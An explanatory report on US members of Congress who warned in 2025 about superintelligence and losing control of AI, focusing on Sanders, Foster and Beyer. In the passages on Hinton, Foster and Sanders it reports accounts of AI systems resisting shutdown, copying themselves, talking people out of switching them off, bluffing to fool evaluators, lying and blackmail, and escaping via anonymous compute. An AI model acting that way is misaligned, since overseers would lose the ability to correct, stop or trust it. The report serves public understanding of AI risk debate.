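# Members of Congress who publicly voiced concern about superintelligence or human extinction in 2025

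## What counts as a statement of concern, and the political setting in 2025

In 2025 a small number of the 535 voting members of the United States Congress said publicly that artificial intelligence (AI) might surpass people, escape their control or wipe them out. They included Senators Bernie Sanders (a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats), Chris Murphy (Democrat, Connecticut) and Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri), and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene (Republican, Georgia). They disagreed about what to do, and some members who took the danger seriously thought that falling behind China would be worse.

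The fear came from outside Congress. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Many leading experts signed it, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) recounts. In late 2025 tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and ordinary citizens signed a stronger statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

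It is hard to establish how politicians understood these warnings, because they used the technical terms loosely and some of the quotations now in circulation are missing their date or their first few words.

### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, has a slightly stricter definition, requiring AI to equal or surpass people at "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Cognitive tasks include analysing data, writing and programming, but not physical labour. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays, because it does only one thing.

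Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, similarly distinguishes AGI, which matches human performance, from superintelligence, which goes far beyond it.

Lawmakers have set a lower threshold for superintelligence. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, applies the term to a system that can "match or exceed" people across most domains, if it can also work alone for long stretches and might alter itself in ways that evade human control. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a 2026 bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, goes further. According to its summary, a system qualifies if it can either match people across "a broad range" of tasks or plan and carry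 out the disempowerment of humanity. A machine that only equals people, which most researchers would call AGI, could therefore count as superintelligence under either text. This matters when comparing a member's speech with the same member's bill.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits the term to cases where a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the system would need the ability to undermine control, for instance by evading monitoring or copying itself to other machines. It would also need a tendency to use that ability, and people would have to deploy it with enough access to do harm. The report distinguishes this active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions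 that they lose control even though no system resists them. A politician who says "we are losing control" may mean either kind.

Loss of control does not require superintelligence. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which compares published definitions, notes that the definition by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, and sets no level of intelligence. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition is the loosest of the three. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which suffices. One is deviating from rules that the designers set, which, read literally, includes a chatbot ignoring an instruction about its tone.

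Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all or nearly all people. A member who warns about losing control of AI has not necessarily claimed that it could cause extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even a permanent loss of control "will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe"; people might survive in a world that they no longer run. Experts disagree about how likely these outcomes are. Some think extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts a common expert estimate at around 10%, though it argues for a treaty to halt superintelligence and is not a neutral source.

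### Where members speak, and the trouble with hearings

An on-record statement is a dated, public statement traceable to a sitting member. Members make them in House or Senate floor speeches, articles under their own names, interviews, press releases and social media posts. In most of these, the member or their staff picks the subject. In an interview, though, a reporter may bring up AI first, but the member can still give a short answer and move on.

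Hearings are different because most members don't choose the topic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the committee's chair decides which bills and issues to take up, invited witnesses speak, and members then take turns asking them questions. The most alarming statements have often come from the witnesses.

A June 2025 House hearing on competition with China shows the effect. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, collected remarks from it. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, prefaced her remark to a witness named Beall with "your testimony makes clear that" and called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats of the day. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said he suspected that what the committee had just heard had "scared the hell out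 of" many of its members. Both may have been sincere, but their remarks are at least as much evidence of how the testimony affected the audience as of what they would have said unprompted.

A fair count of concerned members excludes remarks made at hearings, except where a member's record makes no sense without them. This rule also excludes some remarks that were hardly prompted, such as an opening statement that a chair wrote in advance for a hearing they called on runaway AI. Counting hearing remarks would still be the worse error, because it would inflate the total with members who happened to sit on the committee holding the hearing.

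### Direct, attributed and figurative statements

Members who mention a danger do not all commit themselves to it. A direct statement is one in which the member asserts the danger. In an attributed statement the member reports that experts or other people fear it. In a figurative one the member uses an image without stating the danger. Three invented sentences, one of each:

- "If we build machines smarter than ourselves, we will not be able to switch them off." This is direct.
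- "Top scientists have told me that AI could kill us all." This is attributed. The senator has vouched for the conversation and for nothing else.
- "This bill is the opening scene of a Terminator film." This is figurative. In those films a computer network called Skynet turns on humanity, but the speaker has not said that any real system will, and may mainly dislike the bill.

A hedged statement such as "AI could escape our control" still counts as direct, because the member personally asserts the possibility. A member who cites the scientists and adds "I think they are right" has also made a direct statement. Adding only "We should take them seriously" is not enough, since one can take a warning seriously and still doubt it. A speech that mixes these forms is classified by the strongest claim the member makes in their own voice.

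Quotation can easily obscure whether a member is making a claim or attributing it to someone else. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Its website collects politicians' remarks on a page titled *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* The page quotes Tokuda's sentence from "Artificial superintelligence is one of the largest existential threats" onward. It omits the opening words that credited the witness, so readers can't tell that the remark was attributed or that it came from a hearing.

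### The word "existential"

Tokuda's sentence is also hard to interpret because "existential" has several meanings. In philosophy, an existential risk is usually a risk of human extinction, but *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also records a broader use, for any large risk to the species. Politicians use the word more broadly still, and in Congress an existential threat may be one to the economy, democracy or the nation that need not kill anyone.

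Each use of the word "existential" has to be checked for whose existence is threatened. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill specifies "existential threats to humanity", but members often leave this unclear. For example, "existential threats that we face", said at a hearing about rivalry with China, could refer to threats to the human race or to the United States. Where the context does not settle the meaning, the cautious reading is that the member voiced grave concern but did not mention extinction.

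### From a statement to a law

Members also show concern through their actions. After speaking publicly, a member's usual next step is to introduce a bill, which only members can do. A House sponsor submits it electronically or puts it in the hopper, a wooden box on the House floor, while a Senate sponsor hands it to the clerks. Lawyers in each chamber's Legislative Counsel office help with the drafting. The sponsor may also write to colleagues asking them to cosponsor the bill, and having cosponsors shows that the idea has some support.

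The bill then goes to a committee, where most bills stop. According to the Congressional Research Service, committees receive far more bills than they can pursue in any detail. The chair, who always belongs to the majority party, picks the few that get attention. To advance a bill, the committee holds a markup, a meeting where members vote on changes and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber.

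Even a bill that clears committee may never reach the floor. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills come up. Most of those go through a fast procedure with 40 minutes of debate, no amendments and a two-thirds threshold for passage. In the Senate, it usually takes 60 of 100 votes to end debate on a contested bill. Both chambers must pass identical text, and the president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. All of this must happen within one two-year Congress, which for bills from 2025 is the 119th, ending in January 2027.

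Members of Congress can shortcut the usual process by putting a proposal inside a larger bill that leaders already intend to pass. Supporters of the 2025 plan to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years did this.

Introducing a bill takes some staff time but no one else's permission, and it doesn't commit the sponsor or anyone else to a vote. A senator can introduce one to get a headline and never mention it again. A bill is still slightly stronger evidence of seriousness than a speech, because it needs definitions and penalties that opponents can pick apart. Cosponsors add a little more, particularly if they are from the other party. Committee action is the first step that requires cooperation from the people who control the agenda, who in 2025 were Republicans in both chambers. A Democrat's stalled bill from that year is therefore weak evidence that the Democrat was not serious.

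### An administration that wanted fewer rules

President Donald Trump, a Republican, was moving federal policy in the opposite direction. On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He had already revoked President Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI. The new order directed officials to identify what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy. It also gave them 180 days to write a plan.

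The White House released that plan on 23 July. It was 24 pages long and listed more than 90 federal actions. Good Morning America's report, *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (2025), described its method as "sweeping deregulation". In a section headed "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", the administration proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules, while leaving states free to pass "prudent laws" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, in the policy database AGORA).

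*America's AI Action Plan* acknowledged that experts poorly understand the inner workings of the most advanced systems, and it backed research into explaining and controlling them. But it treated this as a problem of reliability in defence and other high-stakes uses, to be solved through research, with no new duties for the companies. The government's page for the plan describes the country as being in "a race to achieve global dominance". A Democrat who warned about superintelligence in 2025 was criticising the other party's policy, as opposition politicians normally do, while a Republican who did so risked a quarrel with a president of the same party. This makes a Republican's statement more telling than the same statement from a Democrat.

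### Older lines that pass for 2025

Some remarks that people credit to 2025 are older. The best example is Blumenthal's "The future is not science fiction or fantasy", followed by "It's here and now." He said this while chairing a Senate subcommittee hearing on 25 July 2023, the date given on the committee's page for *Oversight of A.I.* (2023). The mistake is easy to make because his office's press release, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, has the quote at the top and refers to "today's hearing" without naming the year.

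The dating error changes the meaning of the speech. According to the official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal noted that several witnesses expected some of the most severe biological dangers within two years. He spoke in 2023, so that meant by 2025, but the wrong date makes it 2027. The speech also contains both an attributed warning and a direct statement. Blumenthal first attributed the warning about "human extinction" to the witnesses and other experts. A few paragraphs later he said directly that "the dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs", although he said this in a hearing and two years before the period covered here.

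## Bernie Sanders: people may lose control of AI

Sanders, the ranking member of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, first approached AI as an issue of wages. In the summer of 2025 he mostly described it as a new way for owners to keep the gains from other people's work. He went on Joe Rogan's podcast on 24 June, and PC Gamer's *'Artificial intelligence is going to displace millions and millions of workers'* reported his AI remarks there as a warning about jobs and a case for a four-day week. A few weeks later he voiced a fear that people could lose control of AI, and he repeated it in most of his later remarks on the subject, usually near the end.

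### The "doomsday scenario"

In July, Gizmodo published an interview with Sanders titled *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI ‘Doomsday Scenario’ That Worries Top Experts*, although the fear of losing control of AI takes up part of one of his nine answers. Before that, he talked about productivity, a 32-hour work week and lonely people befriending chatbots. When the interviewer asked whether the experts he spoke to shared his concern, he said they disagreed with one another, and he described two of the disputes.

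Sanders discussed job losses and control of AI. Some experts expect massive job losses and others expect new work to replace the old. Sanders said of the first group, "I tend to agree with them." He also said that "very, very knowledgeable people", including one he had phoned two hours earlier, worried that humans would be unable to control AI and that it would dominate society. He didn't say whether he agreed with them. He called their concern "not science fiction", but by this he meant only that the people who worry about it are serious.

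Sanders was summarizing what the experts fear when he said "We will not be able to control it" and "It may be able to control us", although both sentences sound like his own claims when quoted alone. Earlier in the interview, he said the issue that mattered most to him was whether workers or "the people on top" would get the benefits.

In October he released a report estimating that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. On 24 October Axios published an interview with him, *Sanders says OpenAI should be broken up* (2025), in which he listed his worries: lost jobs, weaker communication skills, AI companions, and a superintelligent AI that could take over. "This is not science fiction," he said again. Axios paraphrased the list, so it is unclear whether he asserted the danger of a takeover himself or attributed it to someone else.

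### The evening with Hinton

On Sunday 16 November Sanders gave an interview about AI to NBC News and did not mention loss of control at all. NBC News' *Bernie Sanders warns AI could deepen inequality and reshape war* has him on "zillionaires", robot soldiers and teenagers whose best friends are chatbots. Two days later he interviewed Geoffrey Hinton at Georgetown University in Washington. (The host's own recap gives the date as Tuesday the 19th, but the Tuesday was the 18th, the date in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders and ‘Godfather of AI’ to Discuss the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.)

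Hinton is a computer scientist whose work on neural networks laid much of the groundwork for today's AI. He left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and he won the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year. Sanders raised the subject of a takeover by citing the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer, HAL, stops obeying the crew. He asked whether that was a real concern, how likely it was, and what people should do about it, but he made no claim of his own.

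*Can AI and Society As We Know It Coexist?* (2025), from the conservative site Hot Air, transcribes Hinton's reply. Hinton said that an AI agent, a system that acts as well as answers, has to be able to set itself intermediate goals, just as a traveller to Europe first has to get to an airport. He said two such goals help with almost any task. One is to keep existing, since a system that no longer exists cannot finish its work, and the other is to gain more control. He compared this to politicians who want power in order to do good and end up wanting power for its own sake. He also said that AI systems had already tried to deceive people who wanted to turn them off, and had tried to copy themselves to other computers.

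Hinton thought the obvious response, switching such a system off, would fail because a machine much cleverer than people would also be much more persuasive, and could talk the person at the switch out of using it. Sanders sat motionless for a moment and then said, "Um, okay." Hinton did not say in his answer what people should do.

The exchange was the most complete argument for loss of control at any of Sanders's 2025 appearances, but some reports by people who attended left it out. *Bernie Sanders, Nobel Laureate Warn Against AI Misuse, Potential Threats to Democracy*, in the student newspaper The Hoya, covered it. Combs's *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment* focused mainly on jobs. The host's recap, the Georgetown Institute of Politics and Public Service's *AI* (2025), does not mention a takeover either. It describes a show of hands at the end, when many students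 said AI was a positive force in their lives and almost all said they were worried about its impact. Sanders connected their worry to the fear of job loss he hears from working-class audiences.

### The December statements

The Guardian published Sanders's article *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* on 2 December. In the opening paragraph, he wrote of "a very real fear" that a super-intelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. He then asked seven questions. The first six were about who is in charge, jobs, democracy, human relationships, the environment and war. The seventh was "Is AI an existential threat to human control of the planet?"

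What would cease to exist, on that wording, is human control. None of his main 2025 statements mentions extinction.

To support the seventh question, Sanders cited HAL and Hinton's remark that AI would become smarter than humans sooner or later. Hinton had explained at Georgetown why a smarter machine might also be uncontrollable, but Sanders left out that explanation and asked his readers whether greater intelligence "raises the possibility" of losing control. He ended the subject by asking, "How do we stop that extraordinary threat?", which implies that he thought the threat was real. That question was the closest he came in 2025 to asserting the danger.

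Six days later he gave the Senate a longer version of the same text, prompted by President Trump's plan to block state AI laws by executive order. The Congressional Record (2025) shows that he changed the passages on control. He replaced "very real fear" with "some very knowledgeable people believe", and the line about stopping the threat with a statement that leading experts were thinking seriously about the issue. He was a little more careful on the Senate floor to say whose fear it was, which may reflect second thoughts or only a staff member's editing.

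On 16 December, Sanders posted a video on X calling for a moratorium on new data centres, where companies train and run AI. He wrote that a moratorium would "give democracy a chance to catch up". According to Futurism's *If We Don't Get It*, the video deals with billionaires' motives, mass unemployment and emotional dependence on chatbots.

Sanders made his last statement of the year on 28 December, in an hour-long CNN programme about AI. When the presenter, Jake Tapper, asked what he feared most, Sanders began with the rich men behind the technology, whom he called "issue number one", according to the transcript of CNN's *State of the Union* (2025). He then moved to jobs and to children who get their emotional support from machines. He ended, "maybe last, but not least", with Hinton's view that AI would soon be smarter than people. From this, Sanders himself cautiously concluded that the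 fear of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous a concept" as people may have thought.

Sanders devoted about a tenth or less of each statement to people losing control of AI, by a rough count of his own words. He devoted the rest to loneliness, the environment, war and general remarks.

| Statement in 2025 | Loss of control | Jobs, wealth and democracy | Form of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
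| Gizmodo interview, July | 7% | 55% | Attributed to unnamed experts |
| Sanders in the Guardian, 2 December | 9% | 40% | Attributed, until a last line that takes the threat as real |
| Senate speech in the Congressional Record, 8 December | 11% | 40% | Attributed to Hinton and other experts |
| CNN interview, 28 December | 7% | 65% | Attributed to Hinton, with a mild conclusion of his own |

### The argument at its strongest

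By the end of 2025, Sanders had made most of his argument but had not given his own reason for thinking that AI might be hard to control. He gave one in a Senate speech on 25 February 2026, printed in the Congressional Record (2026). Companies make an advanced model by running a huge number of calculations over a huge amount of data, and the experts who build these models acknowledge that they do not fully understand how the models make decisions. Sanders said that AI can already lie, cheat and blackmail, and that in ten years it will be far smarter. Experts who cannot explain how current models work cannot credibly give assurances about future ones.

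Sanders combines this concern with his older arguments. He argues that a few of the richest people in the world decide how fast AI development goes, and that voters have had no say. Those few stand to gain wealth and power if it succeeds, while everyone shares the consequences if it goes wrong. He therefore thinks the country should slow down until its democratic institutions can decide what they want.

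This argument is stronger than its critics usually admit, because it doesn't depend on a forecast or on the billionaires being greedy. Hinton told CNN that he fears AI taking over the world, an outcome he has given a 10 to 20% chance. A voter who thinks that number is far too high can still object to strangers taking the gamble on everyone's behalf, and well-meaning billionaires have no more right to take it than greedy ones.

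The weak point in Sanders's argument is the step from "not fully understood" to "stop". Doctors have prescribed useful drugs for decades without knowing how they worked, because trials had shown what the drugs did. A lack of understanding is a good reason to require tests before release. Whether it also justifies a halt depends on whether tests can catch a system that behaves well only while people are watching, which Sanders did not discuss.

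### Does it stand apart from the case against billionaires?

In principle, Hinton's argument applies no matter who owns the AI system. One built by a public university or a workers' cooperative would have the same reasons to avoid being switched off as one built by a company, and would be just as persuasive.

Sanders's best-known line on AI is in some tension with this concern because it assumes that somebody will control AI. At Georgetown, he said the struggle was not over whether AI is good or bad but over "who controls it and who benefits from it", according to The Hoya. Hinton had told the same audience that perhaps nobody would control it. If Hinton is right, taking AI away from Elon Musk and giving it to the public would change who is nominally in charge without giving the public actual control.

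The remedies he proposed in 2025 were also mostly economic. A shorter working week, a tax on robots and more employee ownership would share out the gains from AI but would not make it easier to switch off. Breaking up OpenAI could increase the risk of losing control if it left more companies racing one another. The data centre moratorium is the exception, because fewer computers would slow AI development whoever was doing it. But when he announced it, he justified it as a way to make the technology work for everyone and "not just the 1%".

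Wealth may explain why the makers of advanced AI keep developing it despite the danger, though it does not explain why the AI would be dangerous. Hinton said on CNN that OpenAI had started out very concerned about the risks and had since put more emphasis on profit. Sanders could have used this to connect his fears about wealth and loss of control, but in 2025 he mostly presented them side by side and left his listeners to choose between them.

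Commentators did choose between Sanders's warning about losing control of AI and his argument against billionaires. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported his December floor speech at length without the passage on losing control, and the speech still made sense. Jacobin's *Bernie and AOC Pump the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) kept the word "existential" but applied it to oligarchs gathering power at everyone else's expense. Hot Air's writer called Sanders a "nutty socialist" but still concluded from Hinton's answer that there might be "legitimate reason to worry". The warning about losing control could therefore persuade someone who dismissed the argument against billionaires. But Hinton's explanation is what persuaded him, and Sanders left it out of his own articles and speeches that year.

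### Critics and his answers

On air, Tapper raised the most common objection to a moratorium on data centres, that it would stifle entrepreneurship and innovation. Sanders replied that technology was not bad in itself, that it should improve people's lives rather than make Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos richer, and that workers should get shorter hours and guaranteed health care. He explained who should gain from AI but not why slower progress would be justified. He didn't mention the risk that AI might take over the planet, which would have been an easy reply if he was convinced of it.

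Writers on the right attacked the moratorium as soon as Sanders proposed it. Hot Air's *Socialists Are the New Luddites* (2025) compared its supporters to the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early 1800s. Lowry (2025), in *The Bernie Sanders Plan to Sabotage the Future*, noted that neighbours object to data centres over noise and water, whereas Sanders opposed them on principle, as a way to constrain AI research. That is a fair account of his aim, since he had openly said he wanted to "slow this process down". In February 2026, after Denver announced its own moratorium, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders released a statement in which he replied that people had seen the idea as "radical, fringe and Luddite" but no longer did. This was a good political reply, but local governments were acting largely over land, water and electricity bills, so their support is little evidence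 of whether AI might escape control.

The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* added that a moratorium would hurt the economy and weaken national security. Sanders addressed the security point in his February speech, saying the United States should not race China to be first to build "an AI that destroys the planet" because nobody should want to win that race. His reply works if such a system would be as dangerous in American hands as in Chinese ones. If people can keep control of it, coming second would put the United States at a disadvantage, and he did not say how large a disadvantage he would accept. When he later held a public discussion with two Chinese experts, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that the real threat to safety was letting another nation "set the global standard", as Pekingnology reported.

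The sharpest criticism of Sanders came from the left and concerned his sources. In *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, published in The Nation, Marx (2026) argued that Sanders was responding to deceptive stories spread by the industry, while Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, consulted people who really understood how AI works. The criticism has some merit, because Sanders relied heavily on predictions about the end of work from Musk and Bill Gates, who both have large investments in AI. Sanders had partly anticipated this criticism in February, when he granted that industry leaders might be exaggerating but said they deserved a careful hearing anyway.

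The criticism is weaker on loss of control, where Sanders's main source was Hinton, a scientist who had left the industry to warn about it. But Sanders relied too much on him. In July 2025 he volunteered that another expert, consulted the day before, was less concerned. By December he no longer mentioned that expert and relied almost entirely on Hinton. He has since also quoted Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, in a 2026 Wall Street Journal article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*. At the discussion with the Chinese experts, he asked outright whether Hinton was exaggerating. However, he gave Hinton's 10 to 20% as the chance that AI "wipes out humanity", while Tapper had given it as the chance of a lesser outcome, that AI takes over the world.

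His language quickly became stronger in 2026. In the February speech he said that he himself was "deeply concerned about the existential threat posed by AI". On 10 August, Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their companies were losing control of the technology and should "stop building machines that humans cannot control". On 3 September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), this made him the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

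## House Democrats who warned of machines beyond human control

Sanders mostly relied on Hinton to explain why people might lose control of AI. Two House Democrats, Bill Foster of Illinois and Don Beyer of Virginia, had their own arguments, and each made a remark in 2025 that qualifies for this report. Brad Sherman of California is probably a third. Lists of worried lawmakers also include Ted Lieu, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Jill Tokuda and Debbie Wasserman Schultz, but their best-known remarks either come from a hearing or can't be traced to a date in 2025.

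| Member | Remark | Date and setting | In the 2025 count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster | AI systems may evolve to deceive, as animals did | Interview, February 2024 | No |
| Foster | AI risk is on the scale of nuclear risk (the show's summary) | Podcast, 6 December 2025 | Yes |
| Beyer | The AI race may be a race "to lose control" | Business forum, mid-2025 | Yes |
| Beyer | Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction matters | No traceable date or setting | No |
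| Sherman | "Engineered intelligence" is more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons | Speech, 2007 | No |
| Sherman | AI may become a "creature" with its own objectives | His website, autumn 2025 or later | Probably |
| Krishnamoorthi | Nobody should release an AI before knowing it is safe | House hearing, June 2025 | No |
| Tokuda | A country's loss of control could create an independent AI actor | House hearing, June 2025 | No |
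| Lieu | AI could "destroy the world, literally" | No traceable date or setting | No |
| Wasserman Schultz | AI's own creators call it an existential threat | No traceable date or setting | No |

### Foster's argument from evolution

Foster spent 24 years as a particle physicist at Fermilab, a national laboratory near Chicago, and first programmed neural networks there in the 1990s, according to *Science and Technology* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster). He explained his worry about AI in an interview with FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, the week House leaders announced a bipartisan task force on AI. That was in February 2024, since the Falls Church News-Press (2024) published a comment on the new task force on the 20th of that month.

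Foster said he had become much more worried over the previous five years because AI algorithms evolve somewhat as living things do. He said that many of the strategies living things have evolved "are deceptive". He thought large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had already shown something similar, "behavior that looks like deceptive behavior", as quoted in Potomac Officers Club's *Physicist Lawmaker*.

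The argument begins with selection: animals vary, and those that do better leave more offspring, whether or not they succeed by deception. Birds are less likely to eat a harmless fly that looks like a wasp. Cuckoos lay eggs that resemble another bird's and leave that bird to raise the chicks.

Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it and keeping the changes that raise its score. The score comes from human judges or automatic tests, and both make mistakes. If fooling the judge is easier than doing the task, some of the changes that raise the score will help the system fool the judge. Training then produces a deceptive system although nobody wanted one. A more capable system can find more ways to deceive, so the problem may get worse as AI improves.

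Suppose a chatbot can correctly answer 80 of 100 questions. An honest version admits that it doesn't know the other 20 and scores 80. A bluffing version makes up 20 plausible answers, gaining a point for each one the judge accepts and losing a point for each one the judge catches. If the judge catches 5, the bluffing version scores 80 + 15 − 5 = 90, and training favours bluffing. If the judge catches 15, the bluffing version scores 70, and training favours honesty.

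The comparison with evolution is loose in one respect, because a model in training does not struggle to survive or reproduce. The Potomac Officers Club's summary is therefore misleading when it refers to survival of the fittest. The chatbot example still works, since it requires only a score and a judge who can be fooled.

A better objection is that people do the selecting. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the tame ones, and developers can similarly penalize deception. But they can penalize only the deception they detect, which may favour bluffs good enough to pass. Foster's argument therefore depends on whether developers can still detect deception as AI systems get better at it. In 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved "alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep expanding its systems at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs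 are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Pachocki's statement supports Foster, though he did not say that the problem was insoluble.

Even if the evolutionary argument is right, it doesn't show that people would lose control of AI. A chatbot that bluffs to please a judge has no plan to take control. Foster would need a further premise, such as Hinton's claim that staying in existence and gaining control help with almost any task. The evolutionary argument adds to Hinton's a reason why people might not notice such a system in time.

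Foster is included for 2025 because of a 70-minute interview on For Humanity, a podcast about extinction risk from AI. The episode, *The Congressman Who Gets AI Extinction Risk*, came out on 6 December 2025, according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast For Humanity*. According to the show's notes, he explains why AI risk "mirrors nuclear risk in scale" and why Congress cannot respond fast enough. The notes also mention a more specific worry, "anonymous encrypted compute", computing power that customers can use without revealing who they are or what they are running. An AI system that had escaped its owners could operate there undetected. One remedy in the notes is to verify how people use large amounts of computing power.

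These are the show's words, and a podcast about extinction has an incentive to make its guest sound alarmed. They are good evidence that Foster took the danger seriously enough to discuss it at length, but they don't show how likely he thought it was. His worry about computing power looks more reasonable now than it might have in 2025. Axios reported that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has since described "self-sovereign" AI agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power.

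### How Beyer changed his mind

Beyer, a former car dealer, enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning at George Mason University in 2022. In March 2023, more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. When TMZ (2023) spoke to Beyer on Capitol Hill, he was dismissive of the letter. He thought the signatories in the industry were mainly trying to hold back their competitors.

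By early 2024, Beyer was unsure about existential risk. When asked about it in FedScoop's *Leading AI-focused congressman on legislative prospects for the tech*, he said "I don't know" and that it would be irresponsible not to find out. He complained that many people in the industry said AGI was far off or that "we can always unplug it", and he did not want to be "calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously". He still considered job losses by far the biggest short-term problem. In *Rep. Don Beyer goes back to school*, an interview with Nover from the same year, he named deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs as his main short-term worries and did not mention extinction.

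In mid-2025 Rep. Beyer told a business forum in Northern Virginia, "I get ever more scared about AI". He said it was possible that the race to be first in AI was "the race to be the first to lose control". Annandale Today's *Rep. Beyer calls for more regulation of AI* reported the event but is undated. Beyer complained at the forum about what Trump had done "in the past six months", which suggests it took place in about July. The statement directly concerns loss of control, though it does not mention extinction. He had just told the audience of business owners that promoting economic growth was his primary responsibility, so he had little to gain from frightening them.

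Beyer wanted to build kill switches into AI and to "slow it down until we figure out how to build it safely". But in 2024 he had been impatient with people who said they could always unplug AI. A switch that engineers design and test in advance is better than a vague assumption that someone will be able to unplug the machine, but Hinton's objection applies to both, since a very persuasive machine might talk people out of using either. Beyer also wanted a publicly available AI model for small companies and professors. That would reduce the power of the four companies he named as able to build advanced AI, but it could also make the technology harder to slow down.

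### One chance in a thousand

Beyer has also said that the country must not ignore thoughtful people such as Hinton as long as they worry about "the end of humanity". He said this holds even if the chance is only one in a thousand, because "one in a 1000 happens". The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* prints the first part of this remark beside his forum quotation, among statements from the summer of 2025, but omits the number and where he made the remark. This report therefore does not count it, and includes Beyer on the basis of other statements.

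The easiest way to test his argument is to multiply the harm by its probability. If AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8 million, which is the average over 999 cases in which nobody dies and one in which everybody does. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so that average equals almost seven years of road deaths.

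A policy that cut the danger by a tenth, from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000, would save 34,000 lives on average, counting only the 340 million people in the United States. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost. By that standard, the policy would be worth up to about $440 billion, or roughly 1.5% of annual US GDP. Research, safety tests and kill switches would cost much less.

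A halt is harder to justify with the same numbers. AI may help develop new medicines, which Beyer told FedScoop was the most exciting thing about it. If a halt cut the risk by a tenth but delayed treatments that would have saved 50,000 Americans, more people would die because of the halt than it saved. With Hinton's 10% in place of Beyer's one in a thousand, the same cut would save 3.4 million American lives on average, making a halt much easier to justify. Beyer's estimate therefore justifies precautions that do little harm, but his call to slow AI down needs either a higher estimate or a way of slowing it that does little harm.

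The standard objection is that this reasoning would justify acting on any remote danger, because someone can always describe a catastrophe and attach a small probability to it. *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, compared fears about AI with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. People who feared this could cite physicists, including two who wrote in 2001 that future colliders would be "black hole factories" if space has more than three dimensions. The collider has been running since 2008, and no such disaster has happened.

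The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because physicists had good evidence that the collider was safe. Cosmic rays with even more energy have been striking the Earth for billions of years. If that evidence brings the chance of disaster down to one in a billion, the expected number of deaths is 8, too few to justify cancelling an accelerator. No comparable record exists for machines more intelligent than people. A one-in-a-thousand chance is also not especially remote, since homeowners routinely insure against fires that are about that likely in a given year.

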